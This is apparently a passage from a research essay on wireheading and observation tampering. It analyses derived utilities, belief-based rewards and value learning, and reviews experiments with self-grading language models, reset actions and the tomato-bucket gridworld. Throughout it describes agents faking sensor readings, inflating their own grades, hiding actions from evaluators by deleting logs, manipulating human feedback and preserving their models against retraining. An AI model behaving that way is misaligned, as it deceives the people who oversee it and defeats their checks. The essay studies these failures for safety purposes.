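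The rules of the example also determine how much the agent would lose with b on. Because r copies the previous value of s, an agent that sees s at every step always knows r and scores 1. Once b is on, the agent has to run the cycle forward in its model, and each 1% event it doesn't see can make its prediction wrong. Its guess about r is right 99% of the time on the second step with b on, 96% on the eighth and 72% on the seventieth, and its accuracy keeps falling towards 50%. The faked readings don't raise the score, which depends on r. But a single step with b on reduces the total score by only 0.01, so a small benefit from some other source could outweigh the loss.

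In Hibbard's second example, the score depends on a hidden variable s, which keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent has one reading, which shows s unless the agent overrides it, and scores 1 if its previous setting of a matches s. If it leaves the reading alone, it can be certain of a match on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it always overrides the reading, it averages 0.5. An agent scored on matching the reading instead of s could fake a reading equal to its previous setting of a and score 1 every time. Only this second agent has a reason to tamper, even though the world and the switches are the same for both.

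Hibbard says that he has two examples and no proof for a broad class of agents. The general proof fills part of that gap by showing that no agent with a derived utility gains from false readings as such. Hibbard's agents also lose something by tampering, but that isn't true of all such agents. If the 1% event never happened, an agent that had learned the first example's rules and its place in the cycle could predict r forever with b on. Hibbard notes that a model-based utility assigns no extra value to continued observation in a deterministic world. The agent would therefore be indifferent to whether b was on.

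The plant robot similarly has no incentive to avoid faking the last reading in its two rounds, because doing so would not change its expected score. Faking the first reading would lower that score by 0.058, the value of the reading. An owner who wants the sensor to keep working until the end has to include that preference in U.

### What the evaluator has to see

Dewey's argument fails if the evaluator can't tell what the agent did. Hibbard gives this as a reason to include actions in the utility calculation, since without them the agent couldn't account for some of its actions stopping it from observing.

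Suppose the plant robot's evaluator receives only the readings, and assumes that the robot sprays 10% of the time and pours the rest. After a wet reading, it calculates the probability that the plant is watered as

(0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.658 / 0.766 = 0.859

Spraying always produces a wet reading, so it scores 0.859. Pouring has an expected score of 0.74 × 0.859 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.716. The robot therefore sprays every time, and the evaluator's 10% is wrong.

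The evaluator needs a record of the action, because making it more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. The robot would gain from spraying until the evaluator assumed that it sprays about 70% of the time. At that point a wet reading would score 0.308, the same as a dry one, so the robot would have no reason to pour either.

A log of the robot's commands may not be enough if the robot can act through other machines. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that builds a second set of sensors and actuators, which it could use both to pursue its own plans and to stage observations for its original sensors. Their remedy, action-observation grounding, restricts the agent's choice to policies that use only its original inputs and outputs. Their idealised Bayesian agents satisfy this by definition, but Everitt and Hutter don't know how to guarantee it in a practical system. They also say it solves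 only part of the problem, since the agent can still use its original actions to tamper with its original sensors.

With a derived utility, the history includes the commands that built the second machine, so an evaluator that understands them can estimate what the machine is doing to the plant. If the robot deletes those commands from the log before the evaluator reads it, the evaluator can only guess.

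### When the planner knows more than the evaluator

The general proof uses the same probabilities to predict histories and to infer outcomes from them. In a real system, separate programs might do these two jobs.

Now suppose the evaluator knows the robot sprayed, but assigns a 0.9 probability to spraying having the same effects on the plant and the sensor as pouring. The planner knows that spraying always makes the sensor read wet. The evaluator's score after a spray and a wet reading is again 0.859, by the same arithmetic. The planner therefore expects a score of 0.859 from spraying and 0.80 from pouring, so it sprays.

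If the planner had the same mistaken beliefs as the evaluator, spraying would have an expected score of 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.73, and the robot would pour. So the robot gains by tampering only because its planner is better informed than its evaluator. This is a serious problem for any design that improves the planner but not the evaluator. Everitt and Hutter suggest that a self-improving agent would probably increase its own intelligence but not that of the component that predicts its rewards, so it could come to reason much better than that component.

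### When the model of the sensor is wrong

When a planner and evaluator share a model, an error in that model can affect both. If the robot's model wrongly implies that spraying the sensor is the best way to water a plant, its derived utility is highest for spraying, and the plant stays dry nine times out of ten.

Further sensor readings may not correct this mistake. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* represents a reward sensor that an agent has fixed at its maximum as a function that returns 1 for every input. The sprayed plant sensor similarly reads wet at every step, as the mistaken robot expects, and provides no evidence about the plant.

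The model must also include more than the sensor's hardware. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an agent that holds a picture in front of its camera. The camera still works, so a model that tracks only the hardware would not detect the deception. The paper therefore defines this kind of tampering by the relationship between the observation and the features of the world that matter for the task. An agent can also change that relationship legitimately, such as by turning its head, so the designer has to decide which changes are acceptable.

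Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that his approach needs an accurate model. He replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler failures than wireheading, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves. This is a fair answer to the complaint that a model-based utility depends on the model, but it underrates the problem of tampering. An agent that mistakes a faked reading for a real one may never observe anything surprising, whereas mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer soon leads to a surprise. A planner that searches for the highest score will also tend to pick actions that its model overrates, so even a rare mistake of this kind can determine what the agent does.

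One safeguard is a source of information that the agent doesn't control. In a setup that Everitt and Hutter discuss, people continue to train the component that assigns the agent's rewards. If the agent fakes its observations, a person can report that things are going badly, and the component learns to give those observations a lower reward. The agent then has to do something useful or fake its observations in a new way. How well this works depends on how fast the component learns and how easily the agent finds new ways to fake its observations. The agent must also have no reason to tamper with the reports themselves.

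### Evaluating predicted futures with the current function

An agent might also tamper with the evaluator. This can benefit an agent that maximises the rewards it will receive, but not one that scores predicted futures with its current evaluation function. Everitt and Hutter describe the difference as simulating evaluations versus evaluating simulations.

Suppose the robot with the full derived utility considers rewriting its scoring program to output 1 for every history. If it planned by predicting the program's future output, it would expect a score of 1 and make the change. If it instead ran its present program on the predicted history, in which the plant is dry, the change would score badly. The difference is similar to the one philosophers draw between using a word and mentioning it. A robot that runs its present program uses the scoring function, while one that predicts the program's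 output treats the function only as something in the world that it can influence. Dewey's observation-utility agents use their scoring function to evaluate predicted histories. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* traces the design to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on agents that can rewrite any part of their own code.

This design doesn't prevent spraying if the current function gives 1 for every wet reading. To prevent it, the function has to give a faked wet reading a different value from a real one, as the derived utility does.

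The designer also needs a function to install, which is a problem if the robot is supposed to do whatever its owner would approve of and nobody can write that down as a program. The robot then has to predict her approval, and it may be easier to change her judgement than to satisfy it. Everitt and Hutter cite a real case in which an agent that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand so that it only looked to a human as if it was holding the object. A derived utility doesn't help if U scores approval, because the agent really does bring about the outcome that U scores.

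In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) still argues that model-based utility functions avoid self-delusion. He treats "corrupting the reward generator" as a separate problem, which can arise when an agent learns its values from people. His solution is a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of humans at another. An agent that judges later outcomes by the values people hold now gains nothing by making them easier to please.

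### Scoring the agent's beliefs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* develops Hibbard's idea into "belief-based rewards". The reward function takes the agent's belief state as input instead of the latest observation, so observations affect the reward only by changing what the agent believes.

Because the agent's score now depends on its beliefs, it seems to have a reason to edit them. The remedy is again to plan with the current model, by predicting what that model would imply given each future history. If the agent made itself certain that the plant was watered and then stopped pouring, its current model would imply that the plant was probably dry, so the edit would score badly.

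Retraining the model causes a further problem, because the new model may represent the same belief differently. Suppose one model represents a 90% chance of state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents it as (0.1, 0.9) because its states are in the opposite order. A reward function based on the first number would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models for the same belief. If the belief state is the internal state of a neural network, the meaning of each number may be much harder to work out.

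The paper considers two ways an agent might plan when its predictive model can change. One kind of agent expects its later actions to follow the later model. It may therefore have a reason to preserve its current model, even against useful training, unless its reward function changes to match. The other kind plans as if it would keep its current model, and ignores how any change would affect its later choices. *Reward Tampering Problems* argues that this second kind has no incentive to influence its future models, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The plant robot's model wouldn't be private if the owner checked a display of the robot's beliefs and watered the plant herself whenever it showed "dry". The robot could then gain by making itself believe that the plant was dry.

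An agent that leaves its model alone can still go wrong if its reward function interprets its beliefs incorrectly. It could then look for belief states that the function wrongly scores as success, much as the cruder robot looks for wet readings. The paper argues that an agent with no reason to change its model keeps a stable relationship between states of the world and belief states. This makes it possible in principle to interpret the beliefs, though someone still has to work out how.

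The belief state also has to contain the relevant fact. Training a model to predict observations rewards it for tracking a fact only if some later observation could depend on that fact. In Baisero and Amato's corridor example, no later observation could depend on whether the agent was carrying a load, so its predictive state left that out.

*Reward Tampering Problems* illustrates a favourable case with a small grid, in which an agent is supposed to push a diamond into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time. It can add fake diamonds to its view, and they move with it as it walks. If it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear. An agent whose reward counts the diamonds it sees in the goal area gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and going there. But since the view can clear again, later observations depend on where the real diamond is, and tracking it helps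 a model predict them. A reward function that reads the real diamond's position from the model's beliefs can reward the agent for moving it.

The paper also shows that a reward function defined on the whole history can solve the problem whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The function only has to give reward for as long as the agent follows that policy. In the grid, it would reward taking one step up, moving right and then stopping. This is close to Dewey's construction for turning any agent into a utility maximiser, and like that construction it has little practical use. The paper acknowledges that programming the policy directly would typically be easier.

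A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward can capture any task that a belief-based reward can. The advantage of using beliefs is that the agent already summarises the history in order to plan. The paper leaves it to future experiments to find out which kind of reward function is easier to design or train, and whether agents can be given an incentive to keep their beliefs transparent.

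## What have experiments with observation-based rewards shown?

The arguments so far concern a planner that finds the best policy for its score. Researchers have also trained or simulated agents that can influence the observation their reward is based on, and checked whether they do so. Most of these agents do not explicitly infer outcomes, so the experiments provide a good deal of evidence about agents that score observations, but very little about whether inferring outcomes would stop them from tampering.

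### Language models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three conditions.

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What determines the reward |
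|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

The tampering action is to award a high grade. Honest and Selfgrade use the same grading prompt, so comparing them isolates the effect of letting the grade determine the reward.

When Llama summarised articles in the Selfgrade condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 in Selfgrade. It was still about 0.55, more than half as large, in Honest, where the grade had no effect on the reward.

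Some of that 0.55 may come from using ROUGE to measure accuracy. ROUGE measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores well below 1, so a model that graded it fairly could look overconfident. This problem affects both conditions, so it doesn't by itself explain the difference of 0.37 between them.

In Selfgrade, inflation was only about 0.20 on the film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that a guaranteed high grade is more attractive when the task is ambiguous. A simpler explanation is that grades can't go above 1, so a model that is right 80% of the time can inflate its average grade by at most 0.20.

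Inflated grades didn't always come with bad answers. Llama mostly abandoned the tasks in Selfgrade, but Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right.

Separating the grade from the reward reduced grade inflation in these two fairly small models. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

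### A capped reward and a reset action

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer tested whether capping a reward protects it from tampering. He trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on small grid puzzles. In one of them, DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on how quickly the agent gets there.

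The agent also gets a reward for relieving three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows with time. The agent's "drive" is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the reward at each step is the fall in drive. Over an episode, the intermediate values cancel:

total reward from needs = drive at the start − drive at the end

The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and can't fall below 0, so no policy can earn more than 0.75 this way.

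Metoyer compared training runs with and without the tampering action, which resets all three needs to zero. The reward function uses these needs, and the agent also observes them. The action does not change the agent's view of the grid.

| Puzzle | Runs that solved it with the reset | Runs that solved it without the reset |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

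The agents did badly even on their own reward. The trained DoorKey agents earned only about 0.7, and an episode that doesn't solve the puzzle earns at most 0.75. On 200 sampled layouts of each puzzle, Metoyer found routes that used the reset once or twice, solved the puzzle and earned at least 1.46. In an exact calculation on a smaller grid, the best policy also resets once or twice and still goes to the goal.

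The agents hadn't learned to press the reset constantly, either. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would press it on 14% of steps. These agents pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when needs grew faster. Their choices were close to random overall. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Metoyer therefore thinks it safer to conclude that PPO failed to learn the task than that it learned to tamper.

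His explanation, which he didn't test, is that an agent acting almost at random presses the reset often enough to collect most of the 0.75, and these frequent rewards obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs fit this account. Of the 80 DoorKey runs, 79 reached the goal at least once. Of those, 77 later failed, and only 7 of the 77 had partly learned the task first.

Metoyer then charged the agent for each reset in DoorKey, with needs growing slowly.

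| Cost of each reset | Runs that solved the puzzle | Median share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

In the small-grid calculation, tampering stops being worthwhile at a penalty of about 0.011 when needs grow slowly and 0.035 when they grow faster. The small grid leaves out the need for new views, so the thresholds in the full puzzle may be higher. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1. He had predicted that at 0.1 the agents would keep tampering and only 3 of 20 runs would solve the puzzle, so the recovery surprised him.

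With the puzzle's reward alone, 11 of 20 runs succeeded. All 20 succeeded when the needs were added, but only 1 did when a free reset was added as well. On the small grid, a free reset improved the best possible score by only 0.012, or by 0.048 with faster growth. A tiny incentive to tamper was therefore enough to make training fail in almost every run, at least for this algorithm and the one set of learning parameters that Metoyer mostly used. This should concern anyone relying on a derived utility to prevent tampering, because the proof doesn't cover failures of training.

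### Tomatoes and a bucket

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on a puzzle from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) in which the agent can tamper with its own view. The agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent's reward depends on how many tomatoes look watered. On one tile, it can put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered without changing any of them. A hidden score counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

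Çağatan and Zhao tested four models on a text version of the grid without training them further. They averaged the results over 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

The gaps between the two scores show that three of the models spent time under the bucket. They may not have gone there for the reward, because the prompt listed the possible actions but didn't describe the goal or the reward. The models also didn't exploit the bucket fully. Çağatan and Zhao put the maximum observed reward at roughly 55, based on the 2017 work, whose episodes could last 100 steps. Even half of that is about twice what GPT-5-mini earned.

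Qwen3-235B-Instruct has no gap, but this is weak evidence of restraint because the model may not have found a use for the bucket. In another puzzle, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score for walking onto a tile that could shut it down, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, but not on the tomato task. One of their puzzles rewards a boat for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to move back and forth over a single arrow, which earned a reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0. A boat that completed laps could have reached a hidden score of about 50. The models exploited a flawed reward rather than tampering with observations, but the training failure resembles Metoyer's. They settled early on an easy source of reward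 and never found the better policy. In a similar puzzle, a prompt encouraging exploration delayed this but did not prevent it.

In the original 2017 experiments, Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement learners, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each of their puzzles. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden scores wherever these differed from the reward. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm has a way to handle such a difference.

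They also raise the fair objection that the agent in their test has no obvious way to know that the bucket is a trick and not an ingenious solution, like turning on a sprinkler. An agent with a model of the tomatoes could often find out by taking the bucket off. Suppose five tomatoes were dry before the bucket went on and look dry one step after it comes off. If a sprinkler had watered them, the probability that all five dried out in that step would be 0.03⁵, or about 1 in 40 million. Knowing that the bucket is a trick would change the agent's behaviour only if its utility depended on the tomatoes themselves.

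### Earlier simulations

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) presents small approximations of AIXI that run in a web browser. Unlike the PPO agents, they have an explicit probabilistic model of their observations. One agent searches a maze for a dispenser, which in the standard version gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75. Another tile alters the agent's sensors so that they report every later reward as about 10^16. The agent plans six steps ahead. It looks for the dispenser until the tampering tile is within that range, then heads straight for the tile and ignores everything else from then on.

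This is a demonstration, with no comparison agent and no reported number of runs. The size of the faked reward also makes the result almost inevitable. The dispenser gives an average reward of 75 per step, so the agent would rate the tile above it even if it thought the tile had only a 1 in 100 trillion chance of working.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, also compares three designs of knowledge-seeker, the kind of agent that Ring and Orseau favoured. Whether noise can trap these agents depends on how the designer defines knowledge. Two of the designs reward observations to which the agent's model assigns low probability. A tile that produces random observations can trap them, because its output always remains improbable. The third design rewards observations by how much they reduce the agent's uncertainty about the environment, so noise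 stops earning it reward. In the thesis experiments, where the dispenser was the only source of noise, the third design had explored nearly 99% of the maze after 200 steps, while the other two had explored 87% and 73%.

*REALab* (2020) introduced a platform where physical blocks in the simulated world store the reward, and the agent can corrupt it by pushing or throwing them. In one version with two blocks, moving the first corrupts the feedback for a single step, while moving the second corrupts all later feedback. The platform's developers intended it as a "unit test for tampering" that designers could run before using an agent in the real world.

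*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) used this platform to study decoupled approval as a possible remedy. In its main task, a large apple worth 10 is hidden behind a door that unlocks when the agent stands on a sensor. Under decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, independently selected action. If the action it takes corrupts the feedback, the corruption doesn't systematically favour that action.

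### Human evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system to do what people rate highly. In the paper's setting, the evaluators see only part of what the system does and form beliefs about the rest. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, training always produces at least one of two faults: "deceptive inflation", in which the system makes its performance look better than it is, and "overjustification", in which it goes to excessive lengths to make a good impression. Experiments in the paper supported these concerns and tested possible remedies.

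In this setting, the human infers the outcomes, and the system can benefit from the human's mistakes. The plant robot could benefit in the same way when its evaluator saw the sensor readings but not the robot's actions. Lang and colleagues also considered a training process that accounts for what the evaluators can't see. In some cases, the evaluators' feedback is then enough to determine what they want, up to a constant that doesn't affect the choice of policy. In other realistic cases, more than one interpretation still fits the feedback.

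### Comparing the two designs directly

None of these experiments compares two agents that differ only in whether they score an observation or the outcome they infer from it. Africa and Ting's Honest condition comes closest, but its reward was an external score, so the model didn't have to infer how good its answer was. Aslanides notes on *AIXIjs*, the website for his software, that utility functions could in principle make agents care about objective states of the world, provided the agents don't delude themselves. But the alternatives to reward he defines there are all forms of knowledge-seeking.

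The tomato puzzle could be used to compare the two kinds of reward directly. Two agents could use the same model and planner, with one scoring how many tomatoes look watered and the other scoring how many it expects are watered, given its whole history. Suppose every tomato is wet when the agents put on the bucket, each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out per step, and the agents keep the bucket on for 20 steps. The first agent would still get the maximum score. The second would expect only 0.97^20, or 54%, of the tomatoes to be wet, so it should have a reason to take the bucket off and water them.

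That prediction assumes the second agent has a correct model of what the bucket does. A useful experiment would run both agents once with a correct model and once with a learned one. If the second agent stayed under the bucket only with the learned model, the cause would probably be errors in that model rather than the decision to score outcomes.

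## Where does the link from observations to outcomes come from?

A derived utility depends on P(e | h), the probabilities used to judge the plant from the robot's record. An observation model doesn't supply these probabilities. As Hay pointed out, the agent can test its predictions of observations at every step. But two models can do equally well on every test and still imply different conclusions about the plant.

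### Models that agree on the readings

Suppose the robot looks after many pots, each with its own sensor. It pours once into each pot and takes one reading. The table compares three models of this setup. In the third, the plants start out watered and pouring usually dries them out.

| Model | Chance the plant is watered after a pour | Chance the sensor is right | P(wet) | P(watered) after "wet" | P(watered) after "dry" |
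|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.973 | 0.308 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.973 | 0.692 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.027 | 0.692 |

All three models predict a wet reading 74% of the time, so single readings can't show which is right, however many we collect. Models A and B give the same probability that the plant is watered after a wet reading but different probabilities after a dry one, and this can change what the robot should do. Suppose a second pour lowers the score by 0.4. Under model A, pouring again after a dry reading adds 0.8 × 0.692 = 0.55 to the probability that the plant is watered, so the robot should pour. Under model B it adds only 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.28, so the robot should wait.

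More readings can separate A from B. If errors are independent between readings, a second reading from the same sensor is enough, because two readings of an undisturbed pot agree 82% of the time under A and 68% under B. If the errors come from reversed wiring, a second reading from the same sensor always repeats the first, so the robot needs a second, separately wired sensor in each pot. Suppose A is true and the robot checks 100 pots with two equally accurate sensors in each. Typically, both sensors will read wet in 65 pots and dry in 17, and they will disagree in 18. The expected counts under B are 58, 10 and 32, so this result favours A by more than 400 to one.

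No number of such sensors can distinguish A from C. Model C is A with the words "watered" and "dry" swapped throughout, so it gives each possible record the same probability as A does. Anyone who has watered a plant would reject C immediately, but they would be using knowledge that doesn't come from the robot's readings. Someone has to tell the robot which of its hidden variables the owner cares about and which value she wants.

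### Matching a description to the learned model

In Hibbard's design, the designer supplies this information as a specification, which could be a text description, a picture, a sound recording or a table of numbers. The agent finds the variable v in its learned model q that fits the specification, and P(e | h) becomes P(v | h, q). In one of Hibbard's examples, the utility function gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent has to find both John Smith and his health in its model.

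The advantage is that the designer doesn't have to know the model beforehand. In Hibbard's world of three hidden variables, the specification was the variable that neither reading shows. This worked because the learned model contained exactly one such variable. Hibbard accepts that a specification may match nothing, or several things. An agent without a match fails, or keeps learning in case a match appears. The match can also change as the agent's model improves.

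The plant robot could easily find more than one variable that matches its specification. Suppose the specification is "whatever becomes true when water is poured and makes the sensor read wet". This rules out the labels in model C. But a detailed model might have one variable for water at the roots and another for water on the probe, and the specification fits the second at least as well. A robot that chose the second would go back to spraying the sensor. The designer could mention roots in the specification, but only after noticing the problem.

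Hibbard assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist and doesn't describe them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* warns that writing a utility function in terms of the agent's internal states may be very hard when those states are opaque, as in a neural network. Hibbard defends the assumption by arguing that designers know a good deal about the physical world, and that nobody could define a good goal for an environment they knew nothing about. He adds that even using a reward signal assumes that the environment accurately tells the agent what it should do. He is right that every design needs some assumption of this kind, but that doesn't make the matching easier.

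### Scoring the program that runs the world

Alex Mennen's variant of AIXI avoids committing to a single model, because it applies its utility function to every program q that fits the record:

value of a plan = sum over q of 2^−|q| U(q, actions)

A program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, so U can take account of facts that the agent never observes.

U is hard to write because it has to accept any program and determine whether that program contains a watered plant. One program might track the moisture in the soil, and another the position of every molecule. A third might print a suitable sequence of readings without containing a plant. Writing U would therefore mean solving Hibbard's matching problem for every possible model.

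The weights also settle questions that the evidence leaves open. If model A takes two bits fewer to write down than model B, it has four times the weight, however many single readings the robot collects. Considering only those two models, the probability that a plant is watered after a dry reading is then

0.8 × 0.308 + 0.2 × 0.692 = 0.385

In a programming language where B is two bits shorter, the answer is 0.615. Normally the choice of language matters less as evidence accumulates. Here there is no evidence to outweigh it, so a designer's choice of language could determine whether the robot pours again. Hibbard's rule has a worse version of this problem, because it would discard the longer model completely.

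### Rewards that the agent never perceives

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, begins with an agent that has two actions and always receives the same observation. One action leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which and can't find out from its observations. The plant robot would be in this position if it had no sensor and two unmarked taps, one that watered the plant and one that drained the pot.

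Both taps have an expected reward of 0.5, so by its own estimates the robot can't do better than choose at random. Kosoy shows that this calculation hides the robot's regret, the amount by which it falls short of an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Suppose the initial state is worth 0.5 and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent that knew the right tap would collect 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, while the robot expects 5. If both are scored by the derived reward, which is 0.5 at every step, both get 5 and the regret disappears. Replacing the true reward with its expected value given the record leaves expected utility unchanged, but it can give an agent that has learned nothing the same score as one that knows the true environment.

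Kosoy's remedy is to give rewards only to states that differ in their observable consequences. An "instrumental state" is a complete set of probabilities for what the agent would observe under every possible course of action. Two states with identical probabilities count as the same state, so they can't have different rewards. The reward of a mixture must also be the average of the rewards:

R(pθ + (1 − p)θ′) = p R(θ) + (1 − p) R(θ′)

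Here θ and θ′ are instrumental states and p is a probability. The reason for the rule is that no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a lottery between the two states.

Kosoy proves that every continuous reward function of this kind corresponds to an experiment, meaning a procedure that is certain to end, with a number attached to each possible record. The average of those numbers equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. The agent doesn't have to keep running the experiment. For example, Kosoy describes an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the paperclips but also makes the machinery ruin them, so the agent should keep the shutter closed most of the time.

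One reading from a sensor that is right 90% of the time can serve as the experiment for the plant. If a wet reading scores 1.125 and a dry one scores −0.125, a watered plant averages 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and an unwatered one averages 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0. These are the values the owner wants.

Those two numbers now encode the link from readings to the plant. For a sensor that is right 80% of the time, they would have to be 1.333 and −0.333. When 74% of readings are wet, the first pair gives an average of 0.80 and the second gives 0.90, so the designer still has to choose between models A and B. A careless choice of experiment also brings back the incentive to tamper. If the experiment is just to read the sensor, a wire that keeps the reading wet earns 1.125, more than any pour could average without tampering. An experiment that began by removing any wires would be safer.

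Kosoy's restriction provides a goal that an agent can learn to pursue. In one example, a robot must sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it has to experiment to find out which metal is heavier. For problems like this, where the agent can identify the state but doesn't know what it is worth, Kosoy proves an upper bound on regret that shrinks towards zero as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. The proof assumes that no mistake is irreversible. In *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues also study agents whose rewards aren't always observable, for example because the agent has to ask a human.

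An agent can maximise the expected value of something it doesn't observe, because this requires only a probability for the result of each action, and the agent can have one without seeing the result. Kosoy's example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to save someone in Africa from malaria. She probably never sees what her donation did, but she can have good grounds for thinking that it makes a death less likely. Similarly, a plant robot whose sensor has been removed should still pour, since pouring gives a 0.8 chance of a watered plant and waiting gives none. Tim Tyler, commenting on a draft of Dewey's paper, objected that an agent has no way to maximise the unobserved. He is right about the two taps, and his objection also applies to learning. If the pump breaks and the robot has no relevant observations, it will still believe that pouring has a 0.8 chance of watering the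 plant.

### Learning the utility function

Dewey suggested that an agent could learn what to value instead of having a fixed utility function. His value learner has a set of candidate utility functions and a rule, P(U | h), for how probable each one is given the history. It scores a history by the average:

u(h) = sum over U of P(U | h) U(h)

The result is another history utility, with uncertainty about what people want in the place where the derived utility has uncertainty about outcomes.

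This formula has to use the agent's future history. *Value learners & wireheading* explains why with the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work. The drone can find out where the customer is, but doing so reduces its utility by a small amount, say 0.1. If the drone judges this plan by its present utility function, either destination is worth 0.5 whatever it finds out, so checking seems only to lose 0.1. It expects 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it instead uses the utility function it will have after checking, so it checks and then delivers the sandwich to the right place.

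The designer of a value learner has to supply a rule for learning the goal rather than the goal itself. That rule also links observations to something unobserved, and it has the same weakness. If the plant's owner says "thank you" after every wet reading, her thanks could mean that she cares about the plant or that she cares about the reading.

### Can the agent push what it learns?

An agent that learns its goal might try to learn an easy one. If P(U | h) is a true posterior, meaning that the agent gets it by applying Bayes' theorem to a single set of beliefs, it can't expect to succeed. For any action a, its average later probability for U is

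sum over x of P(x | a) P(U | x, a) = sum over x of P(U and x | a) = P(U | a) = P(U)

The last step assumes that the action itself neither changes which utility function is right nor provides evidence about it. The agent can expect asking a question to make it more certain, but not more certain of a particular answer.

Suppose the robot gives a 50% probability to the owner wanting her cactus watered. She answers a plain question correctly 80% of the time, so her answer will move the robot's probability to either 80% or 20%. These are equally likely, so the average is still 50%. Now suppose the robot can ask a leading question to which she always says yes. A robot that updates correctly stays at 50%, because she would have said yes either way. A cruder robot, which treats every yes as 80% reliable, moves to 80% each time. If watering the cactus is easier than leaving it alone, the cruder robot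 has a reason to ask the leading question.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates such failures with "Cake or Death", an example named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each a probability of 50%. It can ask which is right before it acts, but in all three versions below it prefers not to. In the first two versions, it can either bake one cake or kill three people. In the third, it might instead be able to bake three cakes or kill one person.

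| What is wrong with the agent's reasoning | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| It judges its later actions by its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| It knows that the answer will be "cake", but stays at 50% unless it asks | 1 | 1.5 |
| It knows that the answer will be "whichever is harder to make", but stays at 50% unless it asks | 1 | 1.5 |

Without asking, the agent makes three of whichever option is easier, each worth half a point to it, for a total of 1.5. In the first version, asking leads to one cake or three deaths with equal probability, and the agent values each cake or death at half a point. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, so the agent doesn't ask. The correction, as with the drone, is to judge each outcome by the values the agent will hold after hearing the answer. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

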